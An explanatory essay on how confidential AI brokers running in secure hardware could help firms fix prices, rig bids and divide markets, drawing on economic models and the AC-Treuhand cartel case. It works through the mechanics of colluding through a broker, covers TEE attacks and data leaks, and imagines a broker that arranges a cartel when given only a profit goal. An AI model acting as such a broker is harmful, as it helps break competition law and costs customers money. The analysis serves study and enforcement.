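# Confidential AI brokers and illegal coordination: cartels, bid rigging and sanctions evasion

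## What is a confidential AI broker, and what coordination is illegal?

A confidential AI broker is an AI system that receives private information from several parties, works out a deal or match between them, and discloses only the output they agreed on beforehand. People have long done similar work. A mediator in a lawsuit hears privately from each side what it would settle for, and an investment banker may know the lowest price a company's owners would take before any buyer does. An AI broker uses a language model, the type of system behind chatbots, to do the mediator's job, and its designers can try to ensure that no trace of the conversation survives.

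The same service could also be used illegally. Antitrust law, called competition law in most countries outside the United States, forbids rival firms from agreeing on matters such as prices. Rivals who want to do so anyway must exchange secrets, settle on terms and leave little evidence, and a confidential broker could help with all three. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, has warned that confidential coordination tools could enable price-setting.

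### How a session works

Suppose a road contractor called Arden wants to buy crushed stone from a quarry. Arden could pay up to $24 a tonne, and the quarry would accept $20. They turn to a broker because neither wants to tell the other its limit. If the quarry knew Arden's limit, for example, it would hold out for $24.

They first agree on which model will do the work, what instructions it will follow, and what it may release at the end. Each then sends in its limit over an encrypted connection, along with any facts that might matter. Arden mentions that its crews work nights in summer, and the quarry mentions that its trucks stand idle after dark. The model uses both submissions to look for terms that each side would prefer to no deal, and may ask either side further questions in private. Any price between $20 and $24 a tonne would be acceptable to both, and night deliveries would save the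 quarry money, so the model proposes $21.50 a tonne, delivered at night. Only that proposal leaves the system. If both accept, they have a contract. Either way, the system deletes the submissions and the model's working notes.

Some information leaks even when everything works. From an offer of $21.50, the quarry can infer that Arden's limit is at least that high, and repeated sessions could narrow the range further. The procedure also doesn't force the parties to be truthful. Arden could claim a limit of $22 in the hope of a better price.

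Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested a version of this on 344 paid participants, who negotiated the sale of a web domain in pairs. In half of the experiment, the pairs kept whatever deal they struck. In the other half, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then interviewed each person privately and drafted a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted it. Both accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75 proposals; the model mostly added terms that the pairs had left out, such as when payment was due and how the transfer would be handled. Average satisfaction was 5.64 on a seven-point scale, against 4.90 without the model. Holding the interviews after the pairs had agreed on a price probably helped, because a buyer with an urgent deadline could then safely mention it. But the stakes were small (a bonus of at most $3),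 and the comparison pairs had no interview, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention.

Human go-betweens often miss trade-offs such as night delivery in exchange for a lower price. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), AI mediators averaged 0.38 on a measure of trade-off suggestions, compared with 0.07 for human mediators.

### Keeping the secret

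The simplest arrangement is to trust the operator, the company that runs the broker. A contract can forbid it to read or keep submissions, and it has a financial reason to protect a reputation for discretion. But the parties cannot check whether it keeps their submissions confidential. An employee could look at them, a hacker could break in, or a court could order the operator to hand over whatever it has kept. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *AIs as Trusted Third Parties*, illustrates the weakness with two people who want to know which of them earns more. They can tell their incomes to someone they trust, who announces the answer, but that person then knows both incomes.

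Cryptography can remove the need for such a person. In multi-party computation, several computers together calculate an answer from secret inputs that none of them can see. One common method splits each secret number into random-looking pieces. Arden might split its limit of 24 into 9,113 and −9,089 and send one piece to each of two servers. Neither piece alone reveals the limit, but the servers can do arithmetic on the pieces and combine only the results.

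The protection disappears if the servers pool what they hold. A negotiation protocol in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) uses three mediators, and the two that hold the pieces can recover all the private information if they collude. The parties must also write their task as an exact calculation, which is easy for "which number is larger?" and very hard for "find terms we would both like". A language model can run under this kind of encryption, but slowly. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, cite a system that takes about five minutes to produce one token (a fragment of a word) from a model that is small by current standards.

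Designers of AI brokers therefore mostly turn to hardware. A trusted execution environment (TEE) isolates a running program and encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read the data. The user checks it by attestation, a cryptographic proof of which program is running inside. Before Arden sends anything, its software sends the remote machine a random number. The hardware computes a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the program it has loaded. It then signs the fingerprint and the random number together, with a secret key that only genuine hardware holds:

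proof = Sign(Hash(program), random number)

Arden's software checks the signature against the manufacturer's public certificates and compares the fingerprint with that of the program both sides approved. If anyone had altered a line of the program, the fingerprints would not match. The random number rules out the replay of an old proof.

This has little effect on speed. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré found that running chat models in a TEE reduced queries per second by 22% for a model with 3 billion parameters but by only 0.3% for one with 32 billion.

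A TEE's weak point is physical access to the machine. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes TEE.fail, an attack that defeats the latest protections from all three major chipmakers. The attacker places a small device between a memory chip and its slot, and must also compromise the operating system. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that a closely guarded data centre resists the attack better, since someone has to install the device. This gives the parties some protection against outsiders, but none against the company that controls the building. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer on one chipmaker's TEE, say that the design isn't meant to stop such attacks, and that users must still trust the chipmaker and trust the host not to tamper with the hardware. Schneier, however, says that physical access is precisely the threat these enclaves are supposed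 to address.

Attestation also identifies a program without showing that it can be trusted. Asad and colleagues point out that the hardware will correctly attest a program that contains a backdoor. By the same reasoning, it would attest a broker built to rig bids, just as it would attest one built to refuse such requests.

The model itself may also leak. Duddu and He tested three small open models as they would run inside a TEE, using questions designed to extract details from a private document. Two models revealed protected details in every answer to these questions, and the third did so in 57% of them. Word-for-word leaks fell to about 1% after extra training and with a second model screening and rewriting the answers. That figure covers only details that an automated detector marked as sensitive, so the true rate may be higher.

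### The model as a trusted third party

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known statement of the general idea. The parties agree on a model, a prompt, and limits on the model's inputs and outputs. The model must retain nothing between sessions, the parties must be able to verify the rules on information flow, and the model must be capable and trustworthy enough for the task. The Google researchers conceded that these conditions were only partly achievable at the time, and that the resulting guarantees are weaker than mathematical ones. But the method can handle messy questions that no one can write down as a formula.

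In one of their examples, several research groups submit lists of their current projects and receive a single yes-or-no answer on whether they are competing with each other. This prevents duplicated work and hard feelings among academics, but rival manufacturers could use the same protocol to learn which products or regions to leave to one another, which might violate antitrust law.

### Selling an idea without giving it away

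*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) works out the economics of one hard case, the sale of an idea. An inventor must describe an idea to sell it, but a buyer who has heard the description may no longer need to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow identified this problem in the 1960s. Non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) are the usual remedy, but they are expensive to enforce and breaches are hard to prove.

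In the NDAI model, inventor and buyer each send an AI agent into a TEE. The buyer gives its agent a maximum budget. The inventor's agent reveals the idea, and the two agents bargain. If both accept a price, the TEE releases the idea to the buyer and the money to the inventor. If either declines, the TEE deletes the session. The buyer receives the idea only after paying for it, so the inventor can safely disclose it to the buyer's agent.

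In the model, the buyer and the inventor split the gain from trade equally. Suppose an idea is worth $10 million with the buyer's investment, and the inventor could earn $4 million from it alone. Without protection, the inventor keeps the idea secret and earns $4 million, while the buyer gets nothing. With the TEE, they split the extra $6 million, so the buyer pays the inventor $7 million and gains $3 million.

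Since TEEs do fail, the model spreads the secret over several providers, k of whom would have to collude to read it. If p is the chance of detecting any one provider's breach and C is the penalty, disclosure is safe for ideas worth up to

Φ = kC × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k

With three colluding providers and a one-in-five chance of detecting each, Φ is about 2.9 times the penalty. An inventor whose idea is worth more than this should reveal only part of it. The agents may also make mistakes. The budget limits how much a buyer can overpay, and the inventor's agent can reject an offer that is too low.

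The NDAI paper considers cryptographic proofs as an alternative but raises a practical objection. A buyer could demand proof that a machine lifts 10,000 pounds on very little fuel, buy the machine, and discover that it is an elephant. A proof covers only the properties someone thought to ask about, whereas an agent inside a TEE can inspect the whole product.

All this assumes the agents know when they are safe. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested this assumption on ten language models. Each model played an inventor's agent and answered a buyer's question about an invention. Bottazzi and Park varied what the model learned about its surroundings. Another model then scored how much of the invention each answer revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The experiment used ten inventions and five repetitions, for a total of 2,000 runs.

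| What the prompt claimed | Attestation check | Average disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| No TEE | Not available | 0.303 |
| TEE | Not available | 0.445 |
| TEE | Passed | 0.468 |
| TEE | Failed | 0.091 |

A claim of security that the models could not check raised disclosure by almost half. A passed attestation is good evidence of safety, but it added very little on average because seven models disclosed more and three disclosed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.57 to 0.16. A failed attestation reduced disclosure in all ten models, by between 40% and 99%.

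The experiment used a simulated attestation and no real TEE, so it measured reactions to evidence rather than skill at checking it. Labs have also released stronger models since. Still, an earlier trial by the same researchers had a similar result: when AI players of the board game Diplomacy could negotiate under NDAI-style secrecy, they formed fewer and weaker alliances. For firms, the problem may be smaller than it looks, because their engineers can verify an attestation with ordinary software and tell the agent to speak freely.

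### What exists in 2026

In March 2025 Schneier called AI third parties "mostly science fiction", but much of the technology now works. Large cloud companies rent out trusted execution environments (TEEs) that can run language models, and Duddu and He have built a proof of concept in which several parties query or compare private data. Yang and Nyarko had a confidential language model propose a binding deal to two real parties, and knew of no earlier published study that had done this. But their participants had to trust the researchers' own system.

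Other designs remain on paper. NDAI is an economic model, and *Facilitating Agreements without Information Disclosure* (Bires, 2025) outlines a scheme in which two language models negotiate with full information and report only a limited part of it. None of these projects is a commercial service in which firms negotiate real contracts through a capable model inside an attested TEE. Evidence on how such a service might help a cartel therefore has to come from the closest comparisons, which are human go-betweens, shared pricing software and simulated markets.

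### Which agreements are illegal

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit competition among themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits such agreements in the United States, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits them in the EU. Suppose Arden has two rivals, Brook and Carr, and all three repair roads in the same region and bid for the same public contracts.

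Price fixing is an agreement among competitors on what they will charge. The agreement doesn't have to set an exact price. Arden, Brook and Carr would be fixing prices if they agreed never to resurface a private car park for less than $40 a square metre. Bid rigging is an agreement among bidders on who will win a contract or what each will bid. If Brook and Carr promise to bid higher than Arden for the county's next road, the county receives three bids from firms that are not competing. Market division is an agreement among competitors to share out customers or territory. Arden might take the north, Brook the coast and Carr the city, with each staying out of the others' areas.

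Information exchange is harder to judge. Trade associations routinely and lawfully publish old or averaged figures. The risk comes from sharing competitively sensitive information, which means non-public facts, such as current prices, costs or planned bids, that would reduce rivals' uncertainty about one another. If the three contractors told each other every Monday what they planned to bid that week, each could raise its bids with less fear of losing, even if nobody had promised anything.

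US courts treat price fixing, bid rigging and market division among competitors as illegal per se. A prosecutor has to prove that the firms made the agreement but not that it caused harm, and the firms cannot defend themselves by showing that their prices were reasonable. All three are also crimes, and individuals can go to prison for up to ten years. Most other restraints of trade fall under the rule of reason, under which a court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. If Arden and Brook openly submit a joint bid for a highway that neither could build alone, they have agreed on a price, but the county has gained a bidder, so a court would normally consider the effects before ruling the bid illegal.

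In the United States, the rule of reason usually also covers information exchange, although an exchange can be evidence of a hidden price agreement. Even without an agreement, EU law can treat an exchange as a concerted practice, meaning coordination in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation.

Arden's contract with the quarry also sets a price, but it is lawful. Arden and the quarry do not compete with each other, and a buyer and seller have to agree on a price before any sale. Arden can still buy elsewhere, and the quarry can still sell to Brook. Lawyers call this kind of agreement vertical, and an agreement between competitors horizontal. The distinction is harder to apply when several competitors coordinate through a partner they all deal with, which US law calls a hub-and-spoke conspiracy.

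### Three contractors, one broker

Now suppose Arden, Brook and Carr all use the same broker. The county invites bids to resurface a road. The job would cost Arden $4.0 million, Brook $4.3 million and Carr $4.5 million, and the county will pay up to $5 million. If the three compete, Arden will probably win with a bid of just under $4.3 million, which Brook can't undercut without losing money. If they coordinate, Arden can win at $4.9 million, and the county pays about $600,000 more.

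In requested coordination, competitors knowingly ask the broker to arrange a restraint of competition between them. The contractors submit their costs and tell the broker to choose a winner. It picks Arden, whose costs are lowest, tells Brook and Carr to bid above $4.9 million, and promises them the next two roads. This is bid rigging, arranged through software instead of a meeting.

The parties can instead give the broker only a lawful goal, such as higher profit, and leave it to coordinate them to reach it. This is called delegated coordination. For example, each contractor writes only that it wants better margins on county work this year. The broker has all three contractors' costs and finds that each would do better if they took turns winning contracts. It gives each one the same advice as before, though none of them asked for a cartel.

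Coordination can also be unwitting, when the parties use the same broker without knowing that their rivals do, or that it links their decisions. Brook believes it has bought a private estimating service. It follows the advice, bids $5 million, loses, and blames the loss on bad luck.

The county pays $4.9 million every time, but the price alone does not show who broke the law. US law punishes the agreement, so rivals do not violate Section 1 merely by watching and reacting to one another in ways that keep prices high, which economists call tacit collusion. A court would need to know what each contractor asked for and what it knew about the others. It might ask the same about the operator and the developer that trained the model, which may be a different company. Much of the evidence would be in the broker's sessions, which the broker deletes.

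## What can a broker do for a cartel that its members cannot do alone?

Cartels are unstable because each member can usually earn more by cheating while the others keep their word. If Arden, Brook and Carr agree to charge $50 a square metre for resurfacing, Carr can quote $48 and take the others' customers. No court will enforce the agreement because it is illegal, so the members have to maintain it themselves. They must agree on terms, share the gains, spot cheats, punish them, keep out new competitors and avoid detection. A broker can help with most of these tasks, but it can do little to keep out new competitors.

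A broker probably helps a cartel most with agreeing on terms. To negotiate honestly, Arden would have to reveal its costs, and if the talks failed, Brook and Carr would know how low it can bid. A confidential broker greatly reduces that risk, as it did when Arden dealt with the quarry. Firms that collude tacitly avoid such talks, but *Regulating Collusion* (Chassang and Ortner, 2022) points out that misunderstandings are expensive and that laboratory experiments show how much communication helps people cooperate. Human intermediaries such as AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, have passed information and recommendations between cartel members.

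A broker can also lower the cartel's costs. If the three contractors simply took turns, Carr would sometimes spend $4.5 million repairing a road that Arden could repair for $4.0 million. A broker that knows everyone's costs can give each job to the cheapest contractor and even out the gains later, but to do that it has to know who won last time. A broker that deletes its sessions would not know this unless the members resubmitted the history every time, so either the broker or the members would have to keep records that are evidence of the collusion.

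How easily members can spot a cheat depends on the market. Many public buyers publish the bids they receive, so Arden would soon see that Brook had undercut it. Private customers often negotiate secret discounts, which are harder to detect. Members could let the broker inspect their invoices and report only whether anyone had broken the agreement, but a determined cheat could submit false invoices.

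Chassang and Ortner observe that successful prosecution in the United States appears to require evidence of overt communication between the firms. Members who deal only with a broker do not need to write to one another, but their prices and customers remain visible.

### How patient must the members be?

Punishment is harder to arrange, and economists study it with a simple repeated game. Suppose n identical firms sell the same product, and all customers buy from whichever firm is cheapest. In each period the firms set their prices simultaneously and then see each other's prices. Let Π be the profit a monopolist would earn per period. If every firm charges the monopoly price, they split the customers equally and each earns Π/n.

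A firm that charges a cent less takes all the customers and earns almost Π, but only once. The others respond by cutting their prices to cost for good, so the cheat earns nothing afterwards. Whether cheating pays depends on the discount factor δ, which is the value today of a dollar of profit next period. A loyal member's share of present and future profits is worth

Π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = Π / (n(1 − δ))

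Collusion holds if this is at least as large as the cheat's one-time gain of Π, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two firms can sustain collusion only if their discount factor δ, the weight they put on next period's profit relative to this period's, is at least 0.5. Three firms need 0.67, and ten need 0.9. Collusion gets harder with more members because each has a smaller share to lose and a larger share to gain by undercutting the others.

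A period in this game is the time it takes other firms to notice a price cut and respond. Suppose a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. If cheating goes unnoticed for a year, at most ten firms can collude. If the other firms notice within a month, the discount factor δ rises from 0.9 to about 0.991 and the limit exceeds 100 firms. A broker that detects cheating sooner could hold a much larger cartel together.

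The condition is easy to meet in theory, but meeting it shows only that an agreement would last once firms had made it. It also assumes that the firms have the same costs, see one another's prices perfectly and face the same demand in every period.

### Hiding demand from the members

Cartel members are more tempted to cheat when demand is high, because undercutting the others wins more sales now while the future punishment stays the same. The economists Rotemberg and Saloner described in 1986 how a cartel may therefore have to cut its prices in a boom to keep its members from cheating.

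Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, show how an intermediary could avoid those cuts. In their model, only the intermediary sees the current level of demand. It sends all the firms the same message, according to a rule they know in advance, and recommends a price, which they are free to ignore.

In a small example of this effect, two firms with no costs together sell s − p units at a price of p. In each period s is equally likely to be 2 (weak demand) or 4 (strong demand), and δ is 0.55. A monopolist who knew s would charge s/2, earning 1 in weak periods and 4 in strong ones.

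Suppose first that the broker discloses demand. Let V be the industry's average profit per period. A cheat gains the other firm's half of today's profit and loses its own half of all future profit. Future profit is worth δ/(1 − δ), or 1.22, times V, so the cartel cannot earn more than 1.22V in any period without prompting someone to cheat. The weak-period profit of 1 is within this limit. The strong-period profit has to stop at the limit, which gives

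V = ½ × 1 + ½ × 1.22V, so V ≈ 1.29

In strong periods the industry earns about 1.57 (1.22 × 1.29) by charging about 0.44. That is less than half the weak-period price, even though demand is higher.

Now suppose the broker doesn't tell the firms what demand is and always recommends a price of 1.5. The firms know only that s averages 3, so they expect to sell 1.5 units between them and earn 2.25 per period. Each firm's share is 1.125, and staying loyal is worth 1.125/(1 − 0.55), or 2.5. Undercutting would bring in 2.25 once and nothing afterwards, so neither firm undercuts.

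The cartel depends on its members not knowing how strong demand is. A firm that knew demand was strong would cheat, because undercutting would earn it 3.75 at once, while staying loyal would be worth 3.25 (1.875 today plus 1.375 in future profit).

The broker can do slightly better by revealing some of the weak periods, in which cheating isn't very tempting:

| What the broker discloses | Price when demand is weak | Price when demand is strong | Average industry profit |
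|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.29 |
| Nothing | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 56% of weak periods | 1.00 if disclosed, otherwise 1.69 | 1.69 | 2.35 |

The cartel comes close to the 2.50 that a monopolist with full information would average. Customers lose more than the firms gain. Average consumer surplus (what buyers were willing to pay minus what they paid) falls from 3.42 in the first row to 1.63 in the second.

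The table overstates how much the broker adds, however. Two firms with no broker and no forecast could also charge 1.5 in every period and earn 2.25, only 0.10 less than under the best disclosure rule. The large gain appears only if the firms would otherwise know demand and the broker can keep them from learning it. That might happen if they had stopped making their own forecasts and relied on its service. The result also depends on the firms' patience, δ. Two firms that receive the same message cannot collude at all if δ is below 0.5, and they can charge the full monopoly price even when everyone knows demand if δ is above about 0.62.

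Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the best rule in their basic model is upper censorship, in which the intermediary discloses demand when it is below a cutoff and otherwise reveals only that it is above the cutoff. Suppose s is equally likely to take any value between 2 and 4, and the rest of the example is unchanged. The cutoff is then about 2.72. When s is below the cutoff, the firms learn its value and charge the monopoly price for it, which is between 1 and 1.36. When s is above the cutoff, they always charge 1.68, the monopoly price for the average undisclosed value of 3.36.

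In good times, therefore, the price stays at 1.68 whether s is 2.8 or 4. This is sometimes more than a fully informed monopolist would charge, such as when s is 3 and the monopolist would choose 1.50. The cartel gives up some profit in these middling periods because mixing them with the strongest ones lowers what members expect to gain by cheating. It can then charge 1.68 when s is close to 4, where it would have had to cut the price if members had known there was a boom.

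The same logic applies to bid rigging, with costs in place of demand. Cartel members are more tempted to underbid the agreed winner when a contract is cheap to carry out, so the intermediary discloses high costs and conceals low ones. The Kumatori contractors in Japan did something similar when they collected the project plans from bidders on their largest job, which made its cost harder to estimate. The rule changes when the firms' products differ. In a standard version, the intermediary generally conceals mid-range demand and reveals the strongest demand along with a price cut.

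Better forecasts can also work against a cartel. In Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker's model in *Collusion by Algorithm* (2019), better forecasting helps colluding firms fit their price to demand, but it also increases the temptation to undercut when predicted demand is high, which can lower prices. Their 2024 paper, *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, concluded that fears about pricing algorithms may be overblown.

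The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about who sees the forecast. Miklós-Thal and Tucker assume that the firms see all of it, as in the first row of the table. Sugaya and Wolitzky assume that an intermediary withholds any information that would trigger a price cut, and they find that prices are then higher at every level of demand. Forecasting software that shows its clients everything may thus weaken a cartel, while a broker that gives them only a price could strengthen one. Even with selective disclosure, a more accurate intermediary can leave customers better off if the uncertainty is about costs, because prices then follow costs more closely.

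The firms also have to trust that the broker is following the rule. If they suspected that it was silent only in the very best periods, they would be tempted to undercut whenever it was silent. This problem doesn't arise in the model, because the firms are assumed to know the rule. A human intermediary can only promise to follow it, whereas attestation would let the firms check which program is running. That would work well for a fixed formula but less well for a language model, whose behaviour is hard to predict even when the firms know exactly which model it is.

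There is little real-world evidence for the theory. Sugaya and Wolitzky think it broadly fits what is known about RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords, but they have no direct evidence that RealPage withheld information to discourage landlords from undercutting one another.

### Secrets between members

Several European cartels took trouble to keep each member's sales figures secret from the others, although textbooks usually advise members to share prices and sales so that they can catch cheats sooner. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, describe how members of a graphite cartel passed around a calculator into which each secretly typed its sales. Everyone saw the total and could work out its own market share, but nobody else's. Producers of plasterboard, copper plumbing tubes and polyethylene sent their figures to an intermediary that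 returned only totals. A wish to comply with antitrust law doesn't easily explain this secrecy, because the cartels were engaged in plainly illegal activity.

Sugaya and Wolitzky's explanation is that information also helps members cheat. They illustrate this with an old story about two sellers who each choose whether to take ice cream or umbrellas to a park. A seller earns $100 if only they have the right goods for the weather, but $30 if both sellers do. If nobody can predict the weather, one brings ice cream, the other brings umbrellas, and each averages $50. With a reliable forecast, both bring whatever will sell, and each earns $30.

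The effect is strongest in cartels that divide up the market. Suppose Brook has the coast to itself and charges $50 a square metre in slow months and $60 in busy ones, with equal numbers of each. Arden, which could do the same work for $40, is considering a raid on Brook's customers. If Arden doesn't know whether the month is slow or busy, it can quote $49 and earn $9 every time, or quote $59 and earn $19 half the time, for an average of $9.50. If it knows Brook's current price, it can quote just below it each time and average $14. Sharing prices therefore makes the raid almost 50% more profitable, and Brook doesn't need shared prices to detect the raid, because it would notice its customers leaving.

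Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a general version of this result. When members can always detect another member selling in their home market, and don't need one another's data to set their own prices there, more information makes the cartel harder to sustain. If either condition fails, some sharing may help the cartel, and the best amount can lie between full openness and full secrecy. In their examples, more patient firms can share more and still sustain the cartel. The supporting evidence is mostly case histories, and Sugaya and Wolitzky describe the statistical link between market division and limited sharing as weak.

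Wolitzky told MIT News that firms accused of price fixing sometimes defend themselves by pointing out how little information they shared. A broker that never shows one member's data to another would give cartel members the same defence, even though withholding the data might help it run the cartel more effectively.

Secrecy can also protect a rigged bid. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, by Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, studies a bidding ring that hid the winning bid from the designated losers when it feared defection. A loser who wanted to take the contract then had to guess how low to bid.

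The example of the three contractors shows why this works. Arden is to win the road contract, and Brook could do the job for $4.3 million. Suppose that expulsion from the ring would cost any member $400,000 in future profit. If Brook knows that Arden will bid $4.9 million, it can bid $4.89 million and make $590,000, which is more than it would lose by being expelled. To keep Brook loyal, Arden could bid no more than $4.7 million.

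The broker can do better by choosing Arden's bid at random. Half the time it tells Arden to bid $4.7 million and half the time $4.9 million, and it tells Brook only to bid more than $4.9 million. If Brook bids $4.89 million instead, it wins only half the time and makes $295,000 on average. If it bids $4.69 million, it wins every time but makes only $390,000. Both amounts are less than $400,000, so Brook obeys. The average winning bid rises to $4.8 million, which is $100,000 more than the county would pay if Brook knew the plan. Arden obeys as well, because when told to bid $4.7 million, it could gain at most $200,000 by bidding higher, and the broker would see the higher bid.

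Ortner, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2024) worked out the most profitable arrangement of this type, in which a mediator gives each firm a private recommendation and everyone knows demand. As Sugaya and Wolitzky note, private messages can earn a cartel more than public ones. Private messages are also more fragile, because a member who finds out what the others were told can exploit it. A human intermediary might tip off a friend or take a bribe. A broker inside a TEE would be harder to corrupt, which may be its clearest advantage. The broker could not stop Arden from telling Brook its bid, but Arden would have no reason to do so.

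### The broker's own profits

These results assume that the intermediary wants to maximise the cartel's profit. A company that sells pricing software wants to maximise its own profit, which can conflict with that goal. Joseph Harrington's *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (2022) found that outsourcing pricing to a third-party developer does not reduce competition, but does make prices more sensitive to demand, which hurts consumers and raises industry profit. *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington and Ortner, 2025) reached a similar result for firms that can override the software's recommendations.

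In their model, many firms sell similar products in many local markets. The developer sees demand in each market and charges a fee for recommending prices. Suppose a firm's sales in each market are a − p + P/2, where p is its own price, P is the average price of its rivals, and a is equally likely to be 2 or 4. There are no costs, every firm uses the software, and all of them are very patient. The model's formulas then give these prices:

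| Who designs the pricing | Price when demand is weak | Price when demand is strong | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm for itself | 1.33 | 2.67 | 2.00 |
| A developer that maximises its fees | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| A cartel | 2.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 |

The developer could recommend the cartel's prices, but its clients would then pay less for the software. High average prices make cancelling the subscription more attractive, because a firm that cancels can undercut all the firms still following the recommendations. Varying the price more from market to market doesn't create this problem, because a firm without the software can't tell which markets are strong.

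In the model, the developer enforces its recommendations by threatening to cut off any firm that ignores them. A cartel's broker could make the same threat, which would be a milder and more precise punishment than a price war. But actual clients follow recommendations less closely than those in the model. Harrington and Ortner cite court papers according to which landlords set rents within 1% of RealPage's recommendation only 40% to 50% of the time. They also disclose that Harrington had worked for a defendant in litigation over such software, though nobody connected with that litigation funded the study.

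These findings are most reassuring about firms that adopt the software independently. *An economic test for an unlawful agreement* (Harrington, 2025) shows that when firms coordinate their decision to adopt it, the developer designs it to maximise their joint profit, as a cartel manager would. Competitors who request coordination have coordinated their adoption in this way. In delegated or unwitting coordination, the operator's incentives depend on how it is paid. A flat fee that each client can cancel discourages high average prices, as in the model, whereas a share of all the clients' profits would give the operator a direct interest in raising prices.

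### What a broker cannot supply

The most obvious limit is that a broker can't control firms that don't use it, including new firms attracted by the cartel's high prices. The members can invite a newcomer to join, but collusion among more firms requires them to be more patient. In the two-firm example, where δ was 0.55, a third firm would raise the minimum δ to 0.67, and no message sent to all three could then sustain collusion.

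A broker also cannot make the cartel's members honest. Attestation can prove which program received Carr's cost estimate, but not that the estimate was true. If the broker gives each job to the contractor with the lowest reported costs, all three have a reason to understate theirs. The broker can reduce this temptation by making the winner give something up in return, perhaps its place in the queue for later jobs, but a member that expects to leave the cartel soon won't care about its place.

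Deposits could partly make up for members' lack of patience. Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that making a firm pay to override a recommendation reduces its temptation to cheat by the amount it pays. In their basic setting, a firm that knew demand was strong gained 0.5 by cheating (3.75 against 3.25), so the threat of losing a deposit of more than 0.5 would keep it loyal. A program like the one that releases payments in NDAI, the scheme for selling ideas, could hold the deposits, which would partly solve the problem that no court enforces cartel agreements. But deposits pass through accounts that investigators can trace, and a member whose deposit disappeared could hardly sue to recover it.

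Prices may also reveal the cartel. Sugaya and Wolitzky suggest that a single high price in most periods, with flexible lower prices when demand is weak, could be a sign of collusion through an intermediary. A broker could disguise this pattern by varying the prices it recommends, but those prices would be less profitable. Even if the sessions are deleted, in requested coordination at least one person at each firm knows what the firm asked for and can report it.

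A confidential broker would therefore make coordination easier but would not remove every obstacle to it. It would probably help most where a few stable firms could already sustain a high price but are afraid to discuss one. Even a perfectly discreet broker would help little where new competitors can enter easily.

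## What did human cartel brokers do, and how were they caught?

The best evidence on how a broker helps a cartel comes from cases involving human brokers. AC-Treuhand, a consultancy in Zurich, served European chemical producers for years under ordinary service contracts. In the Japanese town of Kumatori, an official of the local builders' association told contractors what to bid. Investigators caught both, but a broker who kept the secret would leave no case file, so these cases may make brokers look easier to catch than they are.

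### A consultancy for cartels

AC-Treuhand began in 1993, when managers at the Swiss firm Fides Trust bought out their division. Fides had already been running meetings for cartels, and the same employee represented both companies throughout. Much of the consultancy's other work was respectable, such as managing trade associations and compiling market statistics.

At least three cartels used the service. One sold organic peroxides, which manufacturers use to make plastics and rubber. The other two sold heat stabilisers, which protect PVC plastic from heat. One made tin stabilisers and the other made additives from soybean oil. The European Commission, the EU's competition enforcer, gives the fullest account of the service in *Décision de la Commission du 11.11.2009* (2009), which penalised both heat-stabiliser cartels.

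The tin producers gave each member a quota based on its sales the year before. Each member then reported its tonnage in every country to AC-Treuhand, which worked out the market shares each month and told all the members which of them had sold too much. A firm above its quota had to cut deliveries to a customer or give that customer up to a firm below its quota. The producers also assigned certain customers to a particular supplier and agreed on a minimum price that everyone else would quote those customers, so they would get only worse offers if they shopped around.

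The system depended on members reporting honestly, so about once a year the consultancy's representative visited them to audit their figures. The audits in 1987, when Fides was still in charge, led to corrections of the original quotas. But one small producer told the Commission that it had been able to hide its growth from the others. The members dropped the audits in 1996, and AC-Treuhand's fees fell.

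AC-Treuhand also offered to mediate when members quarrelled, and urged them to compromise. It even proposed market shares for the peroxide producers, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 10 December 2003* (2003).

The Commission had evidence of more than 160 meetings and dinners for the two heat-stabiliser cartels between 1987 and 2000. AC-Treuhand sent the invitations and booked the hotels. The tin group treated even the admission of a new member as routine business. When the British producer Harcros joined in September 1988, its admission was the first item on the agenda. The other members explained the reporting forms and the annual audit, then voted it in.

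### Red, pink and white paper

Much of AC-Treuhand's service consisted of controlling the evidence. At meetings, it handed out pink sheets showing each member's quota and sales, and red sheets recording the discussion of prices and market shares. It collected the sheets at the end, and the colours made it easy to see if someone was about to leave with one. The Commission's decision is inconsistent about whether AC-Treuhand then destroyed the sheets or kept them in Zurich.

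Members could take home the white sheets, which were the official minutes. These covered only the lawful part of the discussion and also included topics that nobody had discussed. In May 1990 the tin producers talked about preparing a document on PVC to pad out the minutes.

The Commission, quoted in The In-House Lawyer's *Commission turns up the heat on cartels*, said the meetings took place in Zurich for "the express purpose of escaping the Commission's jurisdiction". Switzerland is outside the EU, so the Commission's inspectors could not search an office there. AC-Treuhand also refunded the travel costs of the peroxide cartel's participants so that the trips would leave no trace.

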